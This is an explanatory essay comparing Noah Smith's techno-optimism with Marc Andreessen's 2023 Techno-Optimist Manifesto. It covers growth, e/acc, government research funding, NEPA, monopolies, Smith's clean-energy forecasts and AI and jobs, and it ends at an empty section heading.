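# Noah Smith's techno-optimism and his response to Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

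## What did Andreessen's manifesto say, and who was it aimed at?

Techno-optimism is the belief that technology can keep advancing and that its advance generally makes life better. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. The economist Noah Smith endorsed it that week and, five days after it appeared, published his own version, which gives government, regulation and sustainability a larger place. Smith has since become far more worried about AI, so the year of any statement he makes matters.

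Smith studied physics, earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan and taught finance at Stony Brook University, as he recounts in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?* He then wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion until late 2021, when he left to work full time on his newsletter, Noahpinion.

Andreessen began as a programmer. In 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, then founded Netscape, which sold the first commercial one. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which invests heavily in AI companies. The sums have grown large since the manifesto. Stanciuc (2026), in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*, reported a new fund for chips, data centres and robotics. Three days later, George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, announced that the firm's fifth growth fund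 had reached $8.5 billion. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* describes what two of the firm's AI investments, the coding tool Cursor and the model marketplace OpenRouter, brought in when larger companies moved to buy them. Andreessen therefore has a financial stake in how fast AI develops, which doesn't make his argument wrong but is a reason to check its steps.

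### The argument

The manifesto is about 5,200 words long, according to *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023), and many of its sentences begin "We believe". It opens by claiming that "we are being lied to" about technology by people who blame it for lost jobs, a ruined environment and a threatened future. Its reasoning is fairly orderly despite the declamatory style.

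Andreessen starts from the premise that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that a society which stops growing falls to fighting over what it already has, and then decays. He does not try to prove this. He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can last as a source, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and the use of natural resources runs into physical and political limits. He adds that technology made the other two sources possible. He defines technology broadly, as new knowledge and new tools, and believes it can solve any material problem, even one that technology itself caused. His examples are vaccines for pandemics and the Green Revolution for starvation.

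Why leave the job to markets? Andreessen's main reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want, and of what it costs to supply them, lies scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. A central planner cannot gather it, whereas prices carry it to anyone who needs it. He takes a second reason from William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it produces. The other 98% goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". (Smith draws a less comfortable lesson from the same gap, that people will invent too little unless someone else helps to pay.)

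Andreessen also needs to show that machines won't leave people without work, but his reasoning here is weaker. He relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task is time taken from a more valuable one. From this he concludes that a properly free market guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology. But Ricardo's principle shows only that trade is worthwhile, not what wage the less productive party will earn. To fill that gap, Andreessen claims that wages follow workers' productivity and that technology raises it, and he cites 300 years of history as support. That record is good, but almost none of it concerns machines that can do mental work themselves.

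Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land. In this machine, invention lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend, and the new demand draws in entrepreneurs who invent again. Its two basic inputs are intelligence and energy, and Andreessen wants each to keep increasing the other without end. He doesn't explain how, but presumably smarter machines would design better power plants, and cheap power would run more machines. Once both are "too cheap to meter", he expects physical goods to cost as little as pencils, and he thinks such abundance could support 50 billion people or more. But he has just described the societies with the most technology as depopulating, and he never explains why more abundance would reverse that.

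### Energy and AI

Andreessen is most concrete about energy. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries, then increase rich countries' use a thousandfold, then do the same for everyone else. He wants to start with nuclear fission and follow it with fusion. He would revive the plan he credits to President Nixon in 1973, for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and he blames bad ideas for the United States' failure to build them. He sees no necessary conflict with the environment, since fission emits no carbon, and he notes that US carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. He never mentions solar or wind power, which is odd in a programme for very cheap energy.

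The manifesto discusses AI more briefly but in stronger language. Andreessen calls it a "universal problem solver" and a philosopher's stone, since chips are made of sand and "we are literally making sand think". He expects it to prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also emphasizes what he calls augmented intelligence, in which machines make people more capable and so raise their wages. In the passage critics quoted most, he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom an AI could have saved, by preventing that AI from existing, "is a form of murder".

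Some version of the first half of that claim is hard to dispute. If AI speeds up medicine, some people will die because of a delay, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". If fast development carries even a small chance of a very large disaster, then whether a slowdown causes more deaths than it prevents depends on the size of that chance, which Andreessen does not estimate.

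### The enemies

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists the enemies of techno-optimism, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. He writes that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" for sixty years under respectable names. The first is "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, which he does not discuss further. Some of the others come from the technology industry, where companies have teams for "trust and safety" and tech ethics. Risk management, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism and ESG (judging companies on environmental, social and governance standards) come from corporate life more generally. Sustainability, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and degrowth (deliberately shrinking production and consumption) come from environmental thought.

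Andreessen's second, more political list includes statism, central planning, socialism and bureaucracy, but also corruption, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it. He adds experts in an "ivory tower" who never bear the consequences of their advice.

The manifesto gives a full paragraph to one of its enemies, the precautionary principle, which is the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Andreessen argues that this rule would have blocked nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He traces its invention to the campaign against civilian nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Nuclear power is his best example, because people can at least try to measure the harm caution caused there. But the rule he attacks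 is much stricter than ordinary risk management, and he puts both on the same list of enemies. A reader could accept everything he says about reactors and still want AI models tested before release.

### What softens it

The manifesto is less purely libertarian than it sounds. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and he says market wealth pays for things such as social programmes, basic research and national defence. He opposes a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". He concedes that machines take some choices away from people but argues that abundance gives them more choices than they lose.

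Andreessen also denies being a utopian. He says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, which means taking people as they are, testing ideas against experience and expecting change at the margin. That is hard to reconcile with the thousandfold increase in energy and near-zero prices he envisions. He also calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says its adherents come from both left and right. Meyer found both denials implausible, and he is surely right about the second, because a text that names socialism, statism and bureaucracy as enemies takes a political side, however its supporters vote.

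### Effective accelerationism

Much of what the manifesto said had been circulating online for more than a year. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history published in The New Atlantis in early 2024, dates the movement's announcement to a May 2022 tweet by an anonymous account called Beff Jezos. Another founder posted anonymously as Bayeslord. The two belonged to a circle that had met in late-night audio chats on Twitter during the pandemic. Many in the circle were engineers at big technology companies who were tired of bureaucracy and of hearing that their work did harm.

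The e/acc founders' theory is stranger than anything in Andreessen's manifesto. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff starts from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, evolution and intelligence are successive ways of doing this better. Beff sees capitalism as another, a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whoever uses them well. Such a system adapts only if it keeps trying different things. On this view, regulators suppress that variety and rely on models far too simple for the job, so the market should be left to find the uses of each new technology. Beff describes this as following the "will of the universe", and has no particular attachment to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

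Even if the physics were right, it would show what is likely to happen, not what anyone should want. A reader illustrated this in a comment on the post by describing a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the nutrients in the patient's body will be useful to the ecosystem. Andreessen borrows the conclusions without the physics. He too treats the market as a form of intelligence and praises variance, but he insists that the techno-capital machine works for human beings.

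It is easier to say what e/acc opposes than what it wants. It opposes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into the dangers of AI; the name e/acc is a jab at that movement. It also opposes much of AI safety, the field that studies those dangers, and "decels", its word for people who want to slow down. Although the slogans tend to hide it, both founders said they supported work on making AI reliable and aligned with human welfare but objected to letting fear direct it, according to The New Atlantis.

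In 2023 people in the AI industry were arguing over whether to slow down. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. So when Andreessen wrote about "deceleration" that October, he meant real people, many of them technologists. He also attacks regulators, environmentalists and academics, but his invitation to "become our allies" seems aimed mostly at engineers and founders who had begun to doubt their own work.

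Andreessen made his sympathies plain at the end of the manifesto, where he lists "patron saints of techno-optimism" in place of footnotes. The first two entries are the accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, followed by names including Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith, Nietzsche, Land and the fictional John Galt. The founders behind the two accounts were still anonymous then. In December, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of an AI hardware start-up called Extropic, as Fortune (2023) reported. Verdon, like Andreessen, had a business interest in rapid AI development.

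### The reception

Reactions were strong and divided mostly over the manifesto's tone. Meyer, writing the day after publication, said that he craved the same abundance but that Andreessen had left no middle ground between Andreessen's position and the opposite extreme. In Meyer's view, sustainability and risk management help a society choose how to reach that abundance. He also accused Andreessen of fighting straw men, and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That is a little unfair, since the March letter called for a pause on all the most powerful models, whatever their use. Jones noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said many of the same things at a conference the day after the manifesto appeared and caused far less outcry.

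The friendly responses tended to be shorter. Seliger (2023), in *Links*, called the manifesto "Beautiful, needed, and important." Vitalik Buterin (2023) sorted the replies a month later in *My techno-optimism* and put Smith's among the more positive ones, with those of the economists Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans.

Smith endorsed the manifesto in his newsletter's roundup that week, noting a couple of disagreements. He thought an "uncompromising blast of techno-accelerationism" was what people needed after the gloom of the 2010s. But the manifesto's version of techno-optimism was not quite his own, and on 21 October he published his account, *Thoughts on techno-optimism*.

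## Why does Smith expect technology to keep improving life?

Smith starts his essay by distinguishing two kinds of techno-optimism. Positive techno-optimism is the belief that people have a lot of useful technology left to discover. Normative techno-optimism is the belief that new technology will make the world better. He borrows the labels from economics, where a positive claim is about how things are and a normative one is about how they ought to be.

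Drones show why Smith separates positive from normative optimism. He is a positive optimist about them because he expects huge advances in autonomous drones within a decade. He is at best undecided on the normative question. He expects armies to be the main users, and although he allows that machines fighting machines might mean fewer dead soldiers, he isn't confident that powerful new weapons will improve human welfare.

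He then divides each belief again. Passive optimists expect good results whatever people do, while active optimists expect them only if people choose the right policies. That gives four positions:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | People will keep finding useful technology if they choose the right policies | People will keep finding it whatever policies they choose |
| **Normative** | New technology will improve life if people choose the right policies | New technology will improve life whatever policies they choose |

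Someone might mix them, for example by thinking that nothing can stop invention but that only good policy will make it beneficial. Smith holds both the positive and the normative belief, with a reservation about each: discoveries have probably become more expensive, and technology usually improves life for most people but not always. He is more active than passive about both. Andreessen is harder to place because his techno-capital machine sounds as if it would run by itself, but he also thinks bad ideas can stall it. Perhaps his only condition is that other people don't interfere.

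### The argument from choice

Smith's case for the normative belief is moral. He begins with economists' broad definition of technology as any technique that expands the set of things a society can have. It need not expand every individual's options. Phones and the internet, for example, have made it harder for any one person to live off the grid. But he argues that a society could bring the old conditions back if it wanted to, whereas people in 1960 could not have chosen the internet.

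That is true in principle, but people rarely get to make choices that require everyone to act together, and some inventions are very hard to abandon. No country can safely give up nuclear weapons while its rivals keep theirs.

Smith next claims that people should have as much choice as possible. He says he can't prove this and calls it a moral intuition, which he describes as humanism. He applies it fairly consistently. People have chosen to have fewer children as they have grown richer, and if humanity decides to shrink, he writes, "then so be it". He also accepts that people sometimes choose things that make them unhappy.

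In economists' terms, Smith (2026) writes in *Roundup #87*, utility is what people want and happiness is what they end up liking. He was writing mainly about AI, but the post also quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who argues that television isolates people and took up hours they once spent on communal activities. Television is a difficult case for an argument from choice because people chose to watch it. If people often want things they don't end up liking, more choice makes life better only for someone who values choice for its own sake, as Smith does. A reader who cares mostly about happiness will find the argument less convincing.

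Smith needs one more premise, because a society can use its new options against its own members. He believes that on average, over the long run, societies will make collective choices that leave individuals freer too, so some kind of liberalism will eventually win. He compares this view to that of Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who argued that liberal democracy would outlast its rivals. He also lists the evidence against his own view.

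The Soviet Union invented many important technologies but impoverished its people, and its collapse broadly fits Smith's premise. China is a harder case for him because it has combined economic dominance with tightening control, and he doesn't think repressive societies always fail. The Chinese state watches its citizens with the same kind of networked cameras that Americans use to check on a pet rabbit, and he thinks minorities there have the most to fear. He calls this "a stern challenge to my techno-optimism". He answers that life in China is still much better than it was during the Cultural Revolution or in earlier centuries.

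China is surely freer now than it was during the Cultural Revolution, but that is a very low standard. A Chinese citizen can be far richer than in 1970 and have less chance than ever of changing the government. Smith also doesn't pursue the worse possibility that surveillance makes dictatorships harder to overthrow. If it does, technological progress itself weakens the long-run drift towards freedom that his argument depends on.

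Animals are a different problem for Smith's argument because they have no part in humanity's collective choices under any form of government, whereas a dictatorship's failures might be corrected over time. Human expansion has destroyed most animals, Smith writes, "because our choices are not the same as their choices". He sees some movement towards better stewardship in rich countries, but says the problem tempers his optimism. His argument from choice gives no reason to count animals, so his concern for them must rest on something else.

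Smith ultimately relies on his judgement that history has gone well on the whole. He would not return the planet to the conditions of the year 1000, 1800 or 1971, and few readers would. He was less sure about returning it to those of 2012, and said to ask him again in a few years.

### Why there should be more to find

Smith argues from economics that technology will keep improving life. Innovation produces many positive externalities, which are benefits to people who did not pay for the activity that produced them. An inventor may get a promotion, some recognition or occasionally a fortune, but most of the value goes to the firms that copy the invention and the researchers who build on it. As a result, too few people do research, and Smith infers that much remains undiscovered.

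To take an example that is not Smith's, suppose a laboratory is considering a project that would cost $10 million and bring society $200 million in benefits. At the 2% share that Nordhaus estimated as an average for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, the laboratory would keep $4 million and lose $6 million. It drops the project, and society misses a net gain of $190 million. At that share, a project has to produce benefits worth fifty times its cost to break even. Projects that would bring society ten or twenty times their cost don't happen unless someone else helps to pay.

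A public grant of $6 million would let the laboratory break even and leave everyone else $190 million better off, after taxpayers had covered the grant. A patent that raised the laboratory's share to 5% would do the same. Smith lists patents, public research funding and tax credits for corporate research as remedies societies already use, but he thinks they are far too small. He adds that patents hinder some innovation. The example is simpler than real cases, since some firms may keep far more than the 2% average, and many people invent things without expecting to get rich.

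Smith agrees with Andreessen that innovation is a form of philanthropy, but he considers this a problem. He argues that philanthropy has never come close to solving most social problems, and that love of invention won't produce as much invention as society needs either. He sees this shortfall as a reason for governments to spend money.

Smith concedes that discoveries are getting more expensive. In the 1600s, one person with a crude laboratory could discover a fundamental law of nature, while advancing AI takes vast physical resources. If the project above cost $20 million, society would still gain $180 million from it, but the laboratory would need a grant of $16 million instead of $6 million. He thinks richer societies can afford the rising cost, "in the short term at least".

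The externality shows that people search too little for discoveries, but not that many valuable ones remain. The example assumed a discovery worth $200 million. If the best one left were worth $8 million, no subsidy could make it worth finding. To argue that research is still worthwhile, Smith relies on economic models in which extra research spending brings a very high return in GDP. He calls these models "plausible", which seems about right. They draw on past returns, which the stagnationists he disagrees with think were unusually high.

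He also worries that innovation won't get the money it needs. In 2023 Congress was stalling the science funding in the CHIPS Act, a law to support American chipmaking and research, and he feared that political division would make such delays normal. He thought Chinese theft of intellectual property had reduced the reward for innovating in other countries.

### Is this just pragmatism?

These conditions invite the objection that "optimism" is only a matter of tone, because a pessimist could accept the same statements. Someone who thoroughly distrusts the technology industry can agree that well-funded science would discover more and that good policy would spread the benefits. They could also put this gloomily, saying that governments are neglecting research and that technology will serve the rich until politics changes. People divide over whether to judge policies by results or trust markets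 on principle, and on that question Smith sides with the pragmatists against Andreessen.

This is a fair criticism of active optimism as Smith defines it. "Life will improve if we choose well" leaves out how likely we are to choose well, so even someone who thought the chance was tiny could count as an optimist. But Smith believes more than his definition requires. He thinks that technology has usually made life better for most people, that societies tend to choose well in the long run, and that we can still make discoveries valuable enough to justify the resources they take. A pragmatist could reject all three claims. Smith calls himself a "techno-optimist of the will" and admits that the will is hard to muster, so his forecasts, which can turn out wrong, are more useful than the label.

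### How the energy forecasts have fared

Smith's most specific predictions are about clean energy. In *Techno-optimism for the 2020s*, from December 2020, he wrote that the decade's biggest technological revolution would be in green energy and storage, and that technology would make energy cheaper for the first time since the 1960s. He expected this to raise productivity and workers' incomes. A year later, in *Techno-optimism for 2022*, he expected cheap electricity within the coming decade, and perhaps "the first large sustained decrease in electricity costs in over half a century". In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, he predicted that batteries would define the 2020s and ranked them above machine learning. When he reposted that piece in 2024 as *Decade of the Battery*, he thought it still held up.

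Like Andreessen, he has some money at stake. In *Techno-optimism for 2024* he disclosed investments in several start-ups, including one that makes battery-powered appliances.

Smith was plainly right about the growth of solar power. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), by the energy think tank Ember, found that clean sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. Solar generation rose 30% that year to 2,778 terawatt-hours, and solar alone met three quarters of the new demand, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, reported that renewables had overtaken coal for the first time since 1919. Across all energy, including fuel for transport and heating, solar contributed more than a quarter of the growth in supply in 2025, the largest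 share of any source, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Solar's lead is in new supply, and it still provides only about 9% of the world's electricity.

Battery prices have fallen less steadily. In *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), BloombergNEF reported a record low and forecast a further fall in 2026. Packs for stationary storage, such as grid backup, had dropped 45% in a year to $70. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reported that the average price instead rose to $117 in 2026, while storage packs rose 23% to $89. Tariffs were partly responsible, but so was soaring demand for storage, which doesn't suggest the technology is failing. After inflation, packs still cost 92% less than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise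 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Higher prices don't seem to be deterring buyers, as BloombergNEF expects global storage deployments to grow 45% in 2026, according to Colthorpe's *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (2026).

Smith was right that solar power would need cheap storage but wrong about which technology would provide it. In December 2021 he thought the most promising options for large-scale storage were iron flow batteries, stored heat and hydrogen. Lithium-ion batteries have provided most of the storage instead, and BloombergNEF credits "cut-throat competition" among manufacturers for making them cheaper every year. Buyers get most of the gain, which is another example of the externality.

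He has also claimed too much for batteries. In the 2024 repost he wrote that they were solving "almost all of solar's intermittency problem", and in *Techno-optimism for 2024* he said people were using them to provide steady power through the night, rain "and even winter". His claim about the night is reasonable. Batteries moved about 14% of the solar output added in 2025 to other times of day, according to e-mc2.gr's *Clean energy generation exceeded rise in global electricity demand in 2025*, and that share should grow.

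Smith was right when he wrote in 2022 that batteries could not carry energy from one season to another. Chase (2026) explains in *2026 thread of solar-and-storage opinions* that a battery that charges and discharges only a few times a year is extremely expensive, however cheap it was to buy. Chase, an analyst at BloombergNEF, has 13.2 kilowatts of solar panels on an all-electric house in Switzerland and would have needed about 122 kilowatts to get through December without the grid.

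The evidence is weakest for Smith's central prediction, which was about price. Solar panels are cheap, at 11 or 12 US cents per watt, but Chase expects the world to install 584 gigawatts of solar in 2026, down from 655 in 2025, which would probably be the first annual fall. All the panels in a region produce power at the same time, so once a grid has plenty at midday, another panel adds little value. Australia now requires many utilities to offer a plan with three free hours of electricity around noon, but evening prices in Europe were still high during the summer heatwave. Electricity has become very cheap only at certain hours in certain places, which falls well short of the general drop in energy costs Smith had in mind. He did warn in 2021 that solar's cost advantage would fade as its share of the grid grew, unless storage became cheap too.

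The energy record fits active optimism better than passive optimism. In *Techno-optimism for 2022*, Smith attributed the fall in solar and wind costs to government research, followed by subsidies that helped private firms expand, which is roughly what his externality argument recommends. China accounted for more than half of the world's growth in solar capacity and generation in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. China has therefore done more than any other country to support his hopes for clean energy, though it also poses the greatest challenge to his belief that technology makes people freer.

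Evidence from the United States gives less support to his optimism. In early 2024 Smith cited a BloombergNEF projection that electric vehicles would make up more than half of new American car sales by the end of the decade. That now looks doubtful, because General Motors, Tesla and other manufacturers have cut car battery production in favour of storage batteries, as Kothari reported. In his November 2026 introduction to Shoer's *The coming age of sodium-ion batteries* (2026), a guest post on his newsletter, Smith complained that most Americans were missing the importance of batteries and that Republican politicians were attacking the electric car industry.

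## Where do Smith and Andreessen agree and differ on government, regulation and risk?

Smith endorsed the manifesto in a Noahpinion roundup, *At least five interesting things for the middle of your week (#17)*. He calls himself a "dogged techno-optimist" but says Andreessen's optimism is more intense than his own.

Smith and Andreessen agree on a lot. Andreessen presents abundance as more choice about how to live, not only as more goods, and Smith liked this because it is close to his own argument from choice. Smith also singled out as important Andreessen's claim that profits and a welfare system don't conflict. Both reject degrowth. Smith says degrowthers think people can only get richer by extracting more from nature, whereas technology lets people produce more while using less. He also shared Andreessen's reading of the culture. He thought a decade of unrest had turned Americans against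 people with money and status, including technologists, and that it was time for a "useful corrective".

In the roundup, Smith sided with Andreessen overall but disagreed with him on two points. He thought Andreessen underestimated what government does for science and technology. He also took what he called a more balanced view of Andreessen's list of enemies, since he saw some value in many of the ideas on it. He defended sustainability and called existential risk "an important thing to worry about", citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm.

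Smith also calls effective accelerationism (e/acc) "extremely fun" and basically an online reboot of extropianism, a 1990s movement that hoped technology would free people from limits such as ageing. He names his favourite e/acc account, but says nothing about the movement's theory or its hostility to AI safety, so his praise is mostly for its spirit.

In his essay a few days later, Smith expanded the argument about government and also defended bureaucracy, monopolies and regulation. The media scholar Dave Karpf, who disliked the manifesto, called Smith's essay a "more intellectually defensible version" of it.

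### Government and research

Smith finds it hard to think of a major breakthrough that didn't involve both government and private firms. His examples include the mRNA vaccines for Covid, the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and the internet, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, helped to create. The roundup adds Andreessen's own work on the Mosaic browser at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a state-funded research centre. Smith also points out that one of the manifesto's patron saints, the economist Paul Romer, has long campaigned for more public money for science.

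These examples show that governments took part, but not that they were necessary. A private company, Celera, produced its own draft of the human genome at about the same time as the public project, although it also used the public project's data. Smith also doesn't count the public programmes that failed. His case is stronger for basic science, where a firm often has nothing to sell for decades.

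Andreessen's manifesto lists basic research among the things that market wealth pays for, so he presumably isn't against public laboratories. He sees them as something a rich society can afford, while Smith sees them as one of the ways a society gets rich. Both can be true. But *Yes, I am a techno-optimist*, The Elysian's reply to the manifesto, points out that capitalism paid for welfare programmes only because governments taxed the wealth and redistributed it. Much basic research depends on taxes in the same way.

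Andreessen's argument from Hayek against central planning is weak against research grants, because an agency can pay several teams to try different ideas without deciding what anyone will buy. The argument is stronger when officials try to pick which products should win. Smith says his examples aren't planning "in the traditional Soviet sense" but are "certainly statist", and Andreessen lists statism as an enemy.

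Smith wants an "all hands on deck" approach, in which start-ups, large companies, universities and governments each work on what their incentives suit them for. He thinks it equally wrong to treat government as a parasite on inventors and to treat business as a parasite on government. Technology also needs institutions to make it useful. The Soviet Union was first in space, he writes, but its space programme did little for its people.

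### Bureaucracy and lawsuits

Smith and Andreessen are both impatient with rules that stop people from building. Smith's example is NEPA, the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental review of projects with federal involvement. Under the law, an agency must study a project's effects first, but it doesn't have to reject a harmful project. Opponents can then sue on the grounds that the study left something out. Smith complains that they can hold up a project for years even when it already satisfies every environmental law. He says cheap green energy is no use if nobody can get past NEPA to build it.

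Andreessen's list of enemies includes, alongside bureaucracy, "vetocracy", a system in which so many people can block a decision that little gets done. Smith thinks a good bureaucracy is the cure for vetocracy. He wants competent officials who can quickly determine whether a project meets environmental law and approve it if it does.

Andreessen would doubt that such officials exist. He complains about unaccountable experts, and an official who delays a useful project for five years rarely suffers for it. The history of nuclear power gives his view some support. A specialist federal agency licenses American reactors, which is roughly the arrangement Smith recommends, and developers have started very few since the 1970s, though high costs explain part of that. Smith could also say that the agency wasn't competent, but then he would need to explain how a government gets a competent one.

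In May 2025 the Supreme Court changed how NEPA works in practice, in a case about the Uinta Basin Railway, a proposed line in Utah that would mainly carry crude oil. A lower court had ruled that the federal board that approved the railway did not properly consider the extra drilling and refining it would bring. The justices reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. They held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time or place. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concludes that agencies now have more authority to decide the scope of a review. Judges who find a flaw in a review do not always have to cancel the approval while the agency corrects it, according to Perkins Coie's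 *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

Agencies have mostly won since then. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 cases after the ruling in its review of 2025, of which agencies lost one and partly lost another. Opponents have kept suing, but by March 2026 only three lower courts had cancelled an agency's action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). Smith blames the law itself. According to WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the justices put more of the blame on agencies and judges, who they thought had expanded the process beyond what the law says.

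The ruling delivers about half of what Smith asked for. Opponents are now in a weaker position in court, but agencies still have to write the reviews, and the ruling gives them no extra staff or skill. Smith's point about competence also matters more now, because judges will catch fewer of the officials' mistakes.

### Monopolies

Smith accepts that monopolies can stifle economic activity. But he points out that Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and that Google's researchers did much of the early work on generative AI. Neither company kept most of the value of what it discovered. Smith argues that monopoly profits let them ignore this for a while and behave more like universities.

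Andreessen says the motto of every monopoly is "We don't care, because we don't have to." Smith's two examples, Google and Bell, partly support this. Google published the key technique behind modern chatbots in 2017, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, turned it into a hugely popular product five years later. A 1956 antitrust settlement required Bell to license its patents to other firms, which helped the transistor spread. Perhaps monopolies are good at paying for discoveries but bad at getting them to the public. If so, a country would want both large corporate laboratories and competitors who are free to use their discoveries, which fits reasonably well with Smith's "all hands on deck" approach.

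Andreessen's other claim, that markets prevent monopolies, is harder to accept. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google, which had dominated search for well over a decade, had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market.

### Rules that made technology bearable

Smith calls society the "user experience" of technology. Inventors create new options, and a society's laws and habits determine what it is like to live with them. He writes that it took many years to pass the labour rules that made factory work tolerable "instead of hellish". Consumer protection made meat, cars and air travel safe, and environmental rules cleaned up the air and water. The printing press caused a lot of conflict before people learned to use it responsibly, and in 2023 he expected the same of social media.

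Andreessen treats growth as the main cause in this history. He credits technology with higher wages, and claims that a technologically advanced society improves its environment while a stagnant one ruins it. He points to the Soviet Union, whose planners controlled industry and still destroyed the Aral Sea.

That is a good argument against relying on state power alone. It doesn't show that markets clean up pollution without regulation, because the United States had environmental laws as well as markets. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar point in his reply to the manifesto. He wrote that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to make it recover. Governments still have to write such rules, though wealth probably helps a country afford and enforce them.

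### The fruit trees

In a section devoted to sustainability, Smith imagines a small band of people who live off a grove of fruit trees. They can't digest the seeds, so they throw them away or pass them, and new trees grow. Then they learn to cook the seeds and eat them. Everyone gets more calories, and the band's measured GDP rises. But cooked seeds don't sprout, so eventually the trees die out and the people go hungry.

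They could have avoided this by leaving the seeds alone, which is the degrowth solution. Smith would rather they learn to cultivate the trees, eating some of the seeds and planting the rest. He thinks about fossil fuels the same way. Even leaving climate change aside, coal, oil and gas get more expensive to extract in the end, but an industrial society can use them to develop solar power and eventually fusion.

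Smith concludes that the enemy of techno-optimism is short-termism, and that sustainability is one of its goals. He says people should build for their descendants, not to "pump up quarterly earnings". Drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, he argues that the promise of a very bright future is a large part of why people innovate.

Andreessen could accept most of this. The story ends with technology solving a problem that technology caused, as he believes it can, and Smith allows that Andreessen may only be attacking people who use "sustainability" as a cover for degrowth. But neither man gives much reason to expect the solution in time. Fruit trees can live for decades, so the band might eat every seed for a generation before noticing a problem, and new trees take years to bear fruit. Somebody has to look ahead, and perhaps persuade the others to cook fewer seeds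 in the meantime. Smith presents restraint and invention as alternatives, but the band may need restraint to survive until the orchard is ready. Andreessen's list also includes "risk management", which might well be the job of the person who raised such a problem in a modern company.

### Jobs

Andreessen is more confident than Smith about work. The manifesto treats comparative advantage as a guarantee of high employment, while Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, says only that it makes well-paid jobs possible, "perhaps even likely", if AI becomes better than people at everything. In his example, a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human keeps the appointment.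 This works only if something limits AI that doesn't also limit people. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. If AI's owners could outbid everyone else for energy and land, people might end up like horses, which disappeared from cities once the land and labour they needed had more profitable uses. Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI's owners or limiting its use of resources. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he added an introduction that stresses the conditions his argument depends on and calls for some legal limit on data centres. He also assumes that humans will go on owning the AI. Even then, he warns, most people might get a small raise while a few owners become extremely rich. In March 2026 he still wasn't worried about AI causing job losses, according to the episode notes of Turpentine's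 podcast *Econ 102 with Noah Smith and Erik Torenberg*.

### Risk and faith in society

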